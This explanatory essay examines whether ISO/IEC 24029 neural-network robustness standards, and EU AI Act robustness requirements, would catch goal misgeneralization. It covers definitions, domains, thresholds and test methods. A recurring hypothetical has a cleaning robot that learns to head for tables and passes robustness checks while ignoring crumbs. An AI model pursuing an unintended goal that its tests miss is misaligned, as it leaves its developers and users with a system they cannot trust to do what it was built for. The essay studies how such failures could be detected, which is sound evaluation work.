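# Robustness in the ISO/IEC 24029 standards for neural networks, and whether it covers goal misgeneralization

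## The ISO/IEC 24029 series and the background it assumes

ISO/IEC 24029 is a series of international documents on how to assess the robustness of neural networks, the type of computer program behind most of today's artificial intelligence. Robustness here means, roughly, that a system performs as well as before when conditions change. For example, a camera system that recognises pedestrians in sunshine should also recognise them in rain. The series describes ways for an engineer to check this, including statistical measurement, mathematical proof and field trials.

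AI safety researchers study a different failure, called goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills under new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. The camera system in the rain has lost an ability, so its score will drop, but a system that skillfully pursues the wrong goal may or may not score lower, depending on what the score measures. The question is whether an engineer who assesses robustness according to the standards would find the wrong goal.

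### ISO, IEC and the standing of their documents

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies, such as ANSI in the United States and DIN in Germany. IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, sets standards for electrical and electronic technology. The two run a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, whose Subcommittee 42 (SC 42) writes their documents on AI. National bodies send experts to the drafting groups, comment on the drafts and vote on them.

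A technical report only provides information. One example is a planned European guide, CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, whose abstract describes it as informative, with neither guidance nor requirements. An international standard can contain requirements, which ISO and IEC mark with the word "shall", and recommendations, which they mark with "should". Anyone who claims to conform to a standard must meet the requirements in it that apply. ISO and IEC standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer's contract makes them mandatory.

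A Draft International Standard (DIS) has the form of a standard, including "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. ISO is still circulating it to its members for comment and a vote, so the text can change.

### The parts so far

The series began in March 2021 with Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), a 31-page technical report that gives background on existing methods. It defines robustness and sorts the methods into statistical, formal and empirical ones. Because it is a technical report, it sets no requirements that a system could pass or fail.

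Part 2 followed on 1 August 2023. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) is 23 pages long and is so far the only full international standard in the series. It covers formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a network has some property. Part 2 is a separate document because, according to its introduction, statistics can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance under varying conditions, but proving it takes some form of formal analysis.

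Part 3 is intended to cover statistical methods, as Part 2 covers formal ones. According to DIN's project page, ISO/IEC began work on it on 22 August 2023, three weeks after Part 2 was published. ISO/IEC registered the text as a draft international standard (DIS) on 2 December 2025, and the public copy, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), is dated 8 December. The draft contains many requirements. Developers "shall" specify and document their robustness objectives at the inception stage, before design begins, and they "should" work from the system's intended use to the particular difficulties it will meet. None of this is in force. According to the cover page, the document is not an international standard and may change without notice.

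ISO/IEC moved the draft to the close-of-voting stage on 28 April 2026, and its catalogue lists the 16-page document as under development. In September 2026, StandICT.eu, a European portal for standards experts, still listed ISO/IEC's *AI — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* as a DIS. No later stage or published edition seems to have followed by early December 2026. The final text may therefore differ from the December 2025 draft, possibly in places that matter to the question of goals.

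A proposed Part 5 would address whether the methodology applies to AI algorithms other than neural networks. ISO/IEC received the proposal on 6 May 2024, and it was still at the first stage of the process at the end of that year. Its title implies that the existing parts are not guaranteed to apply to other kinds of AI.

### Why Europe has an interest in the subject

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A system can count as high-risk because Annex III of the act lists its use, as it does remote biometric identification, or because it is a safety component in a product, such as a medical device, that is regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I.

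The act states the duty in general terms and leaves the engineering to harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the European Commission's request. For AI, the Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, to write them. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, the request covers ten areas, including robustness. The FAQ also states that once the Commission has reviewed a harmonised standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system built to it meets the corresponding legal requirement. Authorities that disagree bear the burden of proof.

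The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed both dates. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, reports that they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment of 8 July 2026 known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postpones the high-risk duties and gives the late standards as one reason. Those duties, including Article 15, now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products under Annex I. A system already on the market before the relevant date generally comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

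Part 1 of ISO/IEC 24029 has a European edition, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), which CEN approved on 17 December 2023. It reproduces the text of Part 1 with a European cover and foreword. It remains a technical report, so it imposes no requirements in Europe either. SC 42 prepared Part 2 with JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, under a cooperation agreement between ISO and CEN. However, its adoption as a European standard was still only a preliminary project in late 2024. No part of the series is a harmonised standard, so following one does not give a company a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

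CEN and CENELEC are instead writing their own robustness standard, prEN 18229-5 ("prEN" marks a European standard in preparation). It belongs to a series on AI trustworthiness, in which robustness seems at first to have shared Part 2 with accuracy. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is still titled "Accuracy and robustness", though its abstract is now about transparency. Accuracy has since moved to Part 4, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Robustness became a separate project, Part 5, on 4 August 2026, and its page, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, lists no draft yet.

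Nobody outside the committee can tell how much the European text will borrow from ISO/IEC 24029. The Commission says it prefers to build on international standards where they fit the act and to request new ones where they do not. It has already requested a new standard for quality management, because it judged that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management systems, did not match what the act requires. It could take either approach with robustness. If the European drafters adopt ISO/IEC's concept of robustness, anything that concept leaves out will also be missing from the standard that companies use to show they comply with Article 15.

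### The machine-learning terms

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It consists of small units arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A typical unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. With inputs 2 and 1 and weights 0.5 and −0.3, the unit outputs 0.5 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.7. A large network has billions of weights, which nobody sets by hand.

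A classifier is a system that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. The introduction to Part 2 has a simple one, a network that takes in an image and returns a label such as "car" or "airplane". The network reads the brightness values of the pixels and computes a probability for each class, and the label is the class with the highest probability:

label(x) = the class k for which p_k(x) is largest

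Here x is the image and p_k(x) is the probability that the network gives to class k. If "car" gets 0.92 and "airplane" 0.08, the label is "car". ISO/IEC then asks whether the label changes when someone alters an arbitrary pixel. For a given network and image, this question is precise and has a yes-or-no answer, which is partly why so much work on robustness uses classifiers.

The weights come from training. Developers collect examples with the right answers, say 10,000 photographs that people have labelled. They hold back some of these, perhaps 2,000, as test data, because a network can do very well on the examples it trained on and badly on new ones. An algorithm then uses the rest, the training data, to adjust the weights step by step so that the network's answers move closer to the labels. If the finished network labels 1,900 of the 2,000 test photographs correctly, its accuracy is 95%.

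That 95% is a forecast only for photographs that resemble the 2,000 in the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. The Part 3 draft gives the example of a speech recogniser built for German as spoken in Germany. Austrian speakers use words and pronunciations that were rare or absent in its training data. A shift can also happen without any new kind of input. In another of the draft's examples, the recogniser is intended for equal numbers of men and women, but 80% of the actual speakers are men. Suppose, with invented figures, that it transcribes 96% of women's sentences correctly and 90% of men's. Its accuracy is 93% on the intended mix and 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 96 = 91.2% on the actual mix. ISO/IEC counts such a difference as a robustness concern even though the network hasn't changed.

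Most experiments on goal misgeneralization use a different kind of training, reinforcement learning, in which there are no labelled right answers. An agent, meaning a system that acts, tries things out in an environment and receives a reward, a number that scores how well it is doing. A cleaning robot might get 1 point for every crumb it picks up and lose 5 for every piece of furniture it hits, so a run with twelve crumbs and one collision earns 7 points. Training adjusts the policy, the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes, such as turning left when there is a crumb on the left. The policy is usually a neural network too, and the algorithm changes its weights so that the total reward over a run tends to rise. The series covers agents at least in part, because Part 2 includes reachability, a property that concerns whether an AI agent can get into a given set of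 states in a given environment.

The reward is a score for what happened in the training environment, and the developers' intention affects training only through that score. If every crumb in the training rooms lay under a table, a policy of driving to the nearest table could earn as many points as a policy of looking for crumbs. In a room with crumbs beside the sofa, a robot with the first policy would still steer around the chairs, but it would head for the table instead of the crumbs.

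## What the definition of robustness says, and what it means by performance

Part 1 defines robustness as an AI system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances", and adds one explanatory note. The Part 3 draft repeats the definition unchanged. Whether a wrong goal would count against a system depends on what "performance" means. Part 1's list of terms includes "requirement", "test data" and "field trial", but not "performance". The meaning has to come from other ISO/IEC documents, which do not fully agree with each other.

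### The definition phrase by phrase

"Ability" concerns what a system would do, including in conditions it has never operated in. If a camera system has only worked in sunshine, its record cannot show whether it is robust to rain. Finding out requires a test in rain or a proof about its behavior in rain.

Robustness is defined as an ability of "an AI system", which usually contains more than the network. In the Part 3 draft, ISO/IEC accepts organisational measures as a way to achieve robustness, such as handing control to a human operator when the system detects a disturbance. A system can therefore be robust even if its network fails to recognise pedestrians in fog, because the assessor can instead test how accurately the system detects fog.

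"Maintain" applies to the level of performance, and keeping that level sometimes requires changing the output. The camera system should give the same answer as before when a few raindrops land on the lens, but a different one when a pedestrian steps into the road. The draft therefore suggests that developers specify in advance whether they expect the output to stay the same or to change within a limit. Taken literally, the word also means that a system that slips from 95% to 94.9% has failed to maintain its level, so in practice somebody has to decide how large a fall is acceptable.

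"Its level of performance" means that the system is compared with its own earlier performance. A system that scored 70% in normal conditions only has to keep scoring 70%, even if every competitor scores 95%.

In the note on "any circumstances", ISO/IEC explains that Part 1 deals mainly with changes in the input data, but that the definition is broader so as not to exclude hardware failure and other circumstances. Suppose a memory fault flips the sign of the first weight in the unit that turned inputs of 2 and 1 into 0.7. The sum becomes −0.5 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = −1.3, and the unit outputs zero. The camera and the street are the same as before, but the network now computes something else. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* that most research leaves such faults aside and studies changes in the input. Considering only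 input changes is enough for the question of goals, because a robot that encounters crumbs beside the sofa instead of under the table is receiving different inputs.

### Performance and functional correctness

Robustness is defined relative to performance, so checking whether a system has kept its level of performance requires first choosing a measure and taking a reading in normal conditions. The ISO/IEC draft of Part 3 makes this explicit. In it, performance is a quantitative measure of how well the system turns inputs into outputs in typical conditions, and robustness concerns how that measure changes in alternate, extreme or otherwise unwanted conditions.

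The same measurements can be used to analyse performance or to assess robustness, depending on the objective. A developer might compare a speech recogniser's accuracy on recordings with and without background noise to improve the design, which the draft classes as analysis of performance. An assessor might make the same comparison to find out how well the recogniser works under an undesirable condition, which is robustness assessment.

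The draft refers to ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems, for the meaning of "performance". A quality model is a structured list of characteristics, such as reliability and usability, against which a buyer or developer can check a product. That standard, ISO/IEC's *Software engineering — Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation (SQuaRE)* (2023), uses "functional correctness" in its definition of robustness where the draft uses "performance". Functional correctness is the degree to which a system provides correct results with the precision its users need.

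The word "performance" was replaced late in the drafting of ISO/IEC 25059. It was still in the 2022 draft, which Wang and colleagues quote. The final draft explained the word's ambiguity in a passage reproduced by arc42, a website on software quality. Software engineers generally use "performance" for how fast and efficiently a program runs, whereas AI researchers use it for how well a system does its intended tasks. If a robustness standard had left the meaning open, someone could have called a pedestrian detector robust to rain because it runs just as fast in the rain, even if it misses more pedestrians.

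ISO/IEC 22989, the general vocabulary for AI, defines performance much more loosely, as a "measurable result" (ISO/IEC, 2022). The result can be quantitative or qualitative and can even belong to an organisation. A cleaning robot's measurable results include the number of crumbs it collects, its collisions, its speed and its electricity use, and under this definition it could maintain its performance on any of them. Functional correctness narrows the choice to measures of whether the results are right.

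For a classifier, "right" usually means that the answer matches the label a person gave. An agent has no label for each action, so its actions have to be judged by what the agent is for. The vocabulary partly supports this, because it describes an AI system as one that generates outputs for "human-defined objectives". But a separate entry describes an AI agent as taking actions "to achieve its goals", and doesn't specify whether those goals have to be the human-defined ones.

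Even functional correctness is a level, so it can stay the same while a network's individual answers change. ISO/IEC notes that machine-learning systems do not usually give correct results in all observed circumstances, and that developers should expect a certain error rate. Suppose a network mislabels 100 of 2,000 photographs taken in sunshine, and then a completely different 100 of the same 2,000 scenes in rain. Its accuracy is 95% both times, so it has maintained its level of functional correctness, although its answers have changed for at least 200 scenes.

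The standards also differ on how robustness relates to reliability. ISO/IEC 25059 makes robustness one part of reliability, alongside older software qualities such as fault tolerance and availability. According to Wang and colleagues, the draft of ISO/IEC 22989 and an earlier technical report, ISO/IEC TR 24028, instead make reliability part of robustness. ISO/IEC 22989 defines reliability as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results", as quoted in *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a comparison of terms for the trustworthiness working group of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. If robustness includes reliability in that sense, a system that pursues the wrong goal is not robust, because it does not consistently behave as intended.

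ISO/IEC 25059 has a trace of the same idea. Its list of circumstances for robustness begins with unseen, biased, adversarial or invalid data, continues with external interference and environmental conditions, and ends with "attributes related to the proper operation of the system as intended by its developers", which is not a circumstance. TR 24028, as Wang and colleagues summarise it, has very similar words in a statement about which attributes robustness encompasses, so the last item is probably part of that statement turned into a list entry. The text does mention the developers' intention, but this is weak support for an argument that robustness covers goals.

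### "Any circumstances" and "a variety of circumstances"

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a milder definition in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. In that definition, a robust system maintains its level of performance under "a variety of circumstances". NIST credits the definition to ISO/IEC TS 5723, *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022). That glossary covers information technology in general and was compiled largely from existing ISO and IEC vocabularies, which may be why its wording differs from that of the AI standards.

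| Document | Robustness is | What the system keeps level | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1:2021 (Part 1) | an ability | performance | any |
| ISO/IEC 22989:2022 (AI vocabulary) | an ability | performance | any |
| ISO/IEC 25059, 2022 draft | a degree | performance | any |
| ISO/IEC 25059:2023 (quality model) | a degree | functional correctness | any |
| ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, as NIST quotes it | an ability | performance | a variety |

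Because the definition includes the word "any", one failure shows that a system is not robust, but no amount of testing can show that it is. Even a 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image with 256 brightness levels has 256^784 possible versions, or about 10^1888. ISO/IEC acknowledges in Part 1 that tests are unlikely to cover enough of the possible inputs to guarantee a system's performance. No real system meets the definition literally, since a camera system, for example, cannot recognise pedestrians when its lens is covered.

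An engineer can use tests to support a claim of robustness under "a variety" of circumstances, but the claim means little until somebody names the circumstances. A developer could list sun, rain and dusk, test those, and report robustness under a variety of circumstances without trying snow.

ISO/IEC 25059 softens "any" differently, by replacing "ability" with "degree". Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the standard calls for a measurable level of robustness. A system can then be robust to some degree without being perfect. It is less clear how to combine the results from every circumstance into one degree. If accuracy falls by 2 points in rain, 4 in fog and 35 in snow, the average fall is about 14 points and the worst is 35, and the definition does not specify which figure to use. ISO/IEC (2023) lists a new edition of the standard at the draft stage, so the wording may change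 again.

The 24029 series does not use "any" consistently either. The introduction to Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) refers to a system maintaining its performance under "varying conditions", which is close to the NIST wording. Part 1 describes robustness properties as showing how a system performs with atypical data, compared with the data expected in typical operation. Most plausibly, "any" marks the outer limit of the concept, and each assessment covers a chosen part of it.

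That choice greatly affects whether the definition covers a wrong goal. "Any circumstances" includes a room with crumbs beside the sofa even if nobody thought of it, while "a variety" includes it only if somebody listed it. Developers who had thought of such rooms would probably have put them in the training data.

### Hard cases

The Part 3 draft judges robustness by the performance drop, which is performance in expected conditions minus performance in changed ones, and ISO/IEC treats a lower drop as greater robustness. A network that guesses at random among ten equally common classes scores about 10% in sunshine, in rain and with the camera upside down. Its drop is about zero, so it counts as robust by this measure despite performing badly everywhere. Robustness was never meant to stand for quality as a whole, and ISO/IEC 25059 lists functional correctness as a separate characteristic.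 But the drop is uninformative without the baseline performance. A network that falls from 99% to 94% is less robust by this rule than one that falls from 80% to 79%, though most buyers would prefer the first.

A system's performance can also improve under change. Suppose 80% of the people who use the German speech recogniser are women. It scores 96% for women and 90% for men, so its overall score is 0.8 × 96 + 0.2 × 90 = 94.8%, compared with 93% on the equal mix. This is a drop of −1.8 points. Strictly, the system has not maintained its level of performance, but it passes the draft's rule because a negative drop is below any positive threshold. The draft is not quite consistent on this, because its own example of a changed mix of speakers describes different performance, not just worse performance, as a robustness concern.

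The sensible reading is that a system must perform at least as well as before, but an increase is still worth examining. Suppose background noise also reduces the figure for men from 90% to 85%. The overall score is then 0.8 × 96 + 0.2 × 85 = 93.8%, which is still above the original 93%, even though the recogniser has become clearly worse for one in five speakers. The draft partly addresses this by requiring developers to evaluate each part of the domain against its own threshold, which works if they have made men's speech one of the parts.

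The definition is most troublesome when the metric rewards the wrong thing. For example, if 2% of the units a factory camera inspects are defective, a network that labels every unit "fine" is correct 98% of the time. Dimming the lights doesn't change that score, so the network is perfectly robust by the definition even though it never finds a defect. ISO/IEC warns in Part 1 that an unsuitable metric can produce irrelevant or misleading results, and the Part 3 draft requires metrics that are appropriate for the task. Both safeguards rightly apply before the robustness test starts, because the test does not check the metric, and a drop of zero gives nobody a reason to question it.

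### Whether the definition is too abstract to use

Several critics think the definition leaves too much unspecified. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) study what robustness should mean under the EU's AI Act, and they find Part 1 "highly generic". They start from the common intuition that small changes in a robust model's input cause only small changes in its output, and ask how small the changes must be and which output matters. They then try a more careful version, in which performance under some small perturbation stays similar to normal performance, but this still requires specifying which perturbations, which aspect of performance, and how similar. The answers depend on what the system is for, so the definition they reach covers only one case.

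They propose asking two questions of any claim of robustness: robustness *of what*, meaning the aspect of performance that has to stay stable, and robustness *to what*, meaning the changes the system has to withstand. One of their examples is a video filter for children, where showing a harmful video is worse than hiding a harmless one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the filter normally shows 90% of harmless videos, and that 2 in every 1,000 videos it shows are harmful. After a new style of animation appears, the filter shows only 60% of harmless videos, but still only 2 in 1,000 of the videos it shows are harmful. The filter is robust in keeping harmful videos rare, which matters most to parents, but not in showing harmless ones, which matters to the animators whose cartoons it now hides.

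The answer to "to what" varies just as much. Protection against deliberately deceptive inputs is crucial for a self-driving car, but not necessarily for an epidemiologist's model of how a virus spreads. Tamponi and colleagues take that comparison from the philosophers Timo Freiesleben and Thomas Grote, who treat robustness as a relation between four things: a target, a modifier, a domain and a tolerance threshold. The target is what should stay stable and the modifier is what changes. The domain is the range over which it changes, and the tolerance is how much movement in the target is acceptable. One way to write the relation is:

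|T(c) − T(c₀)| ≤ τ for every condition c in D

Here T is the target, c₀ is the normal condition, c is a changed setting of the modifier, D is the domain and τ is the tolerance. For the pedestrian detector, T might be the percentage of pedestrians it finds, c₀ dry weather, c the rainfall, D the range from 0 to 20 millimetres an hour, and τ two percentage points. If the detector finds 97% of pedestrians in dry weather and between 95% and 99% throughout that range, it is robust by this definition. The claim doesn't cover rainfall of 30 millimetres an hour, which is outside D.

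The ISO/IEC definition has all four elements of this relation. The target is the "level of performance" and the modifier is the "circumstances". The word "any" makes the domain unlimited, and "maintain", with no margin, makes the tolerance zero. These two extremes make the definition impossible for any real system to satisfy and hard to apply. An engineer has to replace them with realistic values and specify which performance and which circumstances are meant.

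In Part 1, ISO/IEC instructs assessors to start from robustness goals rather than apply the definition on its own. These goals state how robust the system has to be and which properties are of interest, and they need to be well defined. ISO/IEC's example of a bad goal is that a network should be robust to inputs unlike the ones in its training data. A network could meet that goal fully or not at all, depending on which inputs the assessor picks. Tamponi and colleagues use the same example in their own argument. ISO/IEC also acknowledges that each current method gives only "partial indicators" of some aspect of robustness, and that an assessor has to combine them.

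The criticism is therefore right about the one-line definition but less damaging to Part 1 as a whole. The remaining dispute is over who should set the goals and metrics. ISO/IEC leaves this to each organisation, on the grounds that different situations need different ones. Tamponi and colleagues fear that this leads to arbitrary choices, and they would add sector-specific standards that identify the relevant risks, and a shared repository of tests. Their worry seems justified, because a goal can be precise and still concern the wrong thing. Suppose the makers of a cleaning robot promise that it will have no more than one collision an hour in any of 50 specified furniture layouts. That goal is far better defined than ISO/IEC's example of a bad one, but a robot that drives to the table and ignores the crumbs beside the sofa could meet it.

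## What must be fixed before a test: domain, perturbation and threshold

Nobody can test a system under "any circumstances", so an assessor must decide which inputs the system is meant for, which changes to try, and how large a loss of performance is acceptable. ISO/IEC 24029-1 describes a typical six-step workflow in which most of these decisions come before the first test.

Speed-limit signs make a good example because the EU regulates the systems that read them. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the approval tests for intelligent speed assistance, which works out the speed limit from a camera, map data or both, and warns a speeding driver or limits the car's speed. The regulation illustrates the same decisions in practice, although it is not based on ISO/IEC 24029.

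### The six-step workflow

The workflow begins with the assessor setting robustness goals, which state what to test, which metric to use and which results will count as success. Other stakeholders may then approve these criteria. In an invented example, a carmaker requires that the share of road signs its network reads correctly be at most 3 percentage points lower in heavy rain than in dry weather.

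In step 2, the carmaker plans the test. It chooses the methods, equipment and data, including the range of each variable and the edge cases, and records them in a testing protocol. For the contents of a protocol, ISO/IEC refers to the investigation plan in ISO 14155, a standard on clinical studies of medical devices. The carmaker's protocol might specify 2,000 signs, each photographed once in dry weather and once in heavy rain, with 500 of the pairs taken at dusk.

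In step 3 the carmaker runs the test, on real roads, in a simulation or both. In step 4 it analyses the outcome with the metric from step 1. The network reads 1,960 signs correctly in dry weather (98%) and 1,860 in rain (93%), a drop of 5 points. Step 5 is to interpret the result. If 80 of the 100 extra errors come from the dusk photographs, the drop is 16 points at dusk and only 1.3 points in daylight, so rain is mainly a problem in poor light. Step 6 is to decide whether the network has met its goal. The drop of 5 points is more than the 3 allowed, so it has not, and the carmaker goes back to an earlier step.

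ISO/IEC's examples of what to do at that point are adding goals, changing the metrics, measuring other aspects or replanning the tests. All of these change the test, not the network. That is reasonable if the test was badly designed, but the carmaker could also raise its limit to 5 points and pass.

To guard against this, the Part 3 draft requires developers to set thresholds before the assessment and justify them in writing. Developers should normally set them at the inception stage. If they don't, they can set them during design and development, when they already know the network's baseline performance and can take it into account.

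How strict a threshold should be depends on the use. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, would tolerate much less variation in a model that supports clinical decisions than in one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers. For speed assistance, the European Commission sets the thresholds. The system must have the right speed limit for at least 90% of the total test distance and at least 80% of the distance on each type of road (urban roads, non-urban roads, and motorways and similar roads). Suppose a system is right for 78 of 100 km on urban roads, 145 of 150 km on non-urban roads and 145 of 150 km on motorways. Its total is 368 of 400 km, or 92%, but it fails because it reaches only 78% on urban roads.

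The manufacturer and the authorities also have to agree on an outline of the route beforehand. They must choose it so that the result depends on the system's technical performance and not on an extreme route.

### Domain and attributes

In Part 2, ISO/IEC (2023) defines a domain as the set of possible inputs to a neural network, characterised by attributes of the environment. An attribute is a property that people or machines can distinguish, quantitatively or qualitatively. The EU conditions for speed-limit signs include both kinds. The camera must have an unobstructed view of the sign for at least 1.0 second, which is measurable. The sign must also have no significant damage that materially affects its visual properties, which is a matter of judgement. If the system misreads a faded sign, the manufacturer can argue that the fading was significant and that the sign was outside the domain.

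A bounded domain is a set with a finite number of objects. One of ISO/IEC's examples is the set of all 8-bit colour images with n pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, each value has 256 possible levels, and so the number of images is at most:

256^(3 × n)

The set is finite, though enormous even for small images. The set of all valid English sentences is infinite and therefore unbounded. Developers can still describe such a domain with attributes, such as a maximum sentence length.

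Most possible images are irrelevant, and attributes narrow the set to the inputs that matter. ISO/IEC's example is a system that captures faces. Faces must measure at least 40 by 40 pixels, and detection typically requires more than 70% of the face to be visible. The system works best with the camera at face height, and gets worse as the view moves more than 30 degrees above or 20 degrees below straight on. It also detects half-profile faces, but less accurately. This description mixes limits on the input with statements about how well the system performs. A domain often has no sharp boundary, and a single threshold for all of this one would be too strict for half-profiles or too lenient for frontal views.

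Developers can also produce test cases by changing an attribute of an existing input, such as the angle of a sign or the brightness of the photograph, to get another input in the domain. ISO/IEC recommends that a robustness specification set limits on the attributes, for example "signs rotated by up to 5 degrees" rather than "rotated signs".

In describing what a domain is based on, Part 2 uses "shall" only once, to require that a set of clearly defined attributes determine the domain. It recommends, but does not require, that the training data be representative of the data the network will receive in use. For the cleaning robot, the recommendation matters more, because its developers could define room size, lighting and furniture very clearly and still train it only in rooms where every crumb lay under a table.

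### Why a domain conflicts with "any circumstances"

ISO/IEC 24029-2 calls robustness "inseparable from the domain" because developers can define and evaluate a system's performance only in a particular environment. If the sign reader is shown an X-ray of a hand, its answer can't be compared with a correct speed limit, because none exists. The definition of robustness, however, covers "any circumstances" and is not limited to a domain.

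Freiesleben and Grote's analysis supports Part 2 here. They argue that hardly anything stays stable under every possible change to whatever influences it. If a change never affects the result, it is not a cause of that result, and robustness to it is trivial. For example, the choice of radio station in the car has no effect on a sign reader, so there is no reason to test robustness to it. Robustness is worth assessing when a change can affect the result, and then it has limits.

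However, ISO/IEC acknowledged in the original proposal for Part 2 that a network's domain of use may be open and difficult to confine. Where the boundary is drawn also affects the result. The EU conditions exclude fog, heavy rain and snow that affect the visibility of signs, so a system that cannot read signs in a snowstorm can still pass. That may be a sensible minimum for approval, but a driver in northern Finland learns very little from "robust within its domain" unless the domain is stated next to it.

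### In-domain and out-of-domain robustness

In the Part 3 draft, ISO/IEC treats the intended domain as one region among all the inputs a system could in theory receive, and considers what happens both inside and outside it. In-domain robustness concerns special conditions inside the domain. For the recogniser of German as spoken in Germany, these include distant background voices, a poor microphone and a corrupted audio file. They also include technical terms borrowed from English, which are atypical but have become part of the language.

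Out-of-domain robustness ("OOD robustness" in the draft) concerns inputs or conditions that typically occur outside the intended domain. An assessor could test the recogniser on Austrian German alone, on Austrian and Swiss German, or on every form of German outside the intended domain, including those of Belgium and Luxembourg. A test on Austrian German shows users what to expect if they use the system in Austria, but ISO/IEC notes that it does not imply the system is designed for Austrians.

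The same condition can be in-domain or out-of-domain, depending on how the developer describes the domain. A foggy photograph would be out-of-domain for a carmaker that adopts the EU conditions, but in-domain if the carmaker advertises its system for all weathers. The draft therefore requires organisations to document the intended domain, which side of its boundary they are assessing, and the atypical circumstances or alternative domains they have considered.

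The recogniser whose speakers turn out to be 80% men is harder to classify. The ISO/IEC draft counts its data as out-of-domain because the distribution differs from the intended one, even though each recording could come from the intended domain. Under Part 2's definition, the data is still in the domain, because a domain is only a set of possible inputs. The draft in effect makes the frequency of each kind of input part of the domain.

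A change in the mix is at least easy to analyse. With the earlier invented figures of 90% accuracy for men and 96% for women, and m as the fraction of speakers who are men, the overall accuracy in per cent is:

accuracy = 90m + 96(1 − m) = 96 − 6m

At m = 0.5 this is 93%, and if every speaker is a man it is 90%. No mix can therefore lower overall accuracy by more than 3 points, as long as the accuracy within each group stays the same. The developer can calculate this without new recordings. The developer cannot calculate the effect of Austrian German this way, because results from speakers in Germany do not determine how the network will handle unfamiliar words and pronunciations.

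In the draft, ISO/IEC counts adversarial examples (inputs that someone has altered slightly to make the network answer wrongly) as in-domain, without explaining why. Presumably the reason is that a photograph of an intact sign still shows an intact sign after tiny changes to its pixels. That reasoning works less well if an attacker puts stickers on the sign itself, since the EU conditions exclude signs with significant vandalism. Adversarial examples also almost never arise by chance, so one could call them out-of-domain by the logic of the 80% example.

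The draft is also inconsistent about distribution shift. It discusses shifts away from the training data under in-domain robustness, after assigning differently distributed data to the other category. The intended domain can include conditions that the training data lacks. For example, a room with crumbs beside the sofa is well inside the domain the cleaning robot's developers intended, but unlike any room the robot trained in. An assessor who looks only for conditions outside the intended domain would never test the robot in that room.

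### Two ways to find perturbations

The assessor needs specific perturbations whether the test stays within the domain or goes beyond it. A perturbation can be a single event, noise in all or part of the input, or a gradual change along some dimension, such as dimming light. The Part 3 draft describes two ways of finding them.

The top-down route starts from the intended use and breaks it into parts. For a self-driving vehicle, the developer divides the environment into weather, lighting and road conditions, then weather into types such as rain, fog and snow. ISO/IEC recommends this route at the inception stage, when there is no system to observe yet. The bottom-up route starts from perturbations observed in real data, such as field failure reports, and uses them to find categories nobody had listed.

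The draft mentions that both routes have "merits and drawbacks" but doesn't name them. The top-down route's main weakness is that it can produce only conditions that somebody thinks of. It also tends to produce them one at a time, although rain at dusk may be much worse than either rain or dusk alone. The draft requires developers to test perturbations separately where possible, and also in "meaningful" combinations. Ten perturbations have 1,013 combinations of two or more, so someone must again judge which are meaningful.

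The bottom-up route can reveal surprises, but usually only after they have happened, and only if someone recognises them as failures. For example, the speed-assistance regulation requires manufacturers to report how much of the time or distance drivers observe the limit that the system perceives and how much they override it. An override may mean that the system misread a sign or that the driver was in a hurry. Similarly, the owner of a cleaning robot that always heads for the table may assume that it hasn't reached the sofa yet.

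ISO/IEC also assigns the draft's statistical methods to the two routes. Some of the methods it classes as bottom-up don't need a perturbation specified in advance to estimate how likely a network is to fail. They can find unexpected failures before anyone is harmed. They search the network's possible inputs, although the draft's description of the bottom-up route suggests they would start from field data.

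### Statistical, formal and empirical methods

Once the domain, perturbations and threshold are set, the assessor can choose a method. ISO/IEC distinguishes three kinds in Part 1. Statistical methods apply mathematical metrics to datasets, formal methods prove a mathematical property over a domain, and empirical methods rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement. With each kind, the assessor can answer one question about a system in given conditions and a related question about what happens when those conditions change. The examples in the last column apply the methods to the sign reader.

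| Method | Question about the system | Question when conditions change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Does the property reach a target threshold? | How does measured performance change? | What share of 2,000 signs does the network read correctly in rain? |
| Formal | Is the property provable on the domain of use? | Do the new conditions still belong to that domain? | Does the label stay "50" for every rotation of this photograph up to 5 degrees? |
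| Empirical | To what degree does the property hold in the scenario tested? | Does it still hold in other scenarios? | Do expert drivers find the system's behaviour satisfactory on mountain roads? |

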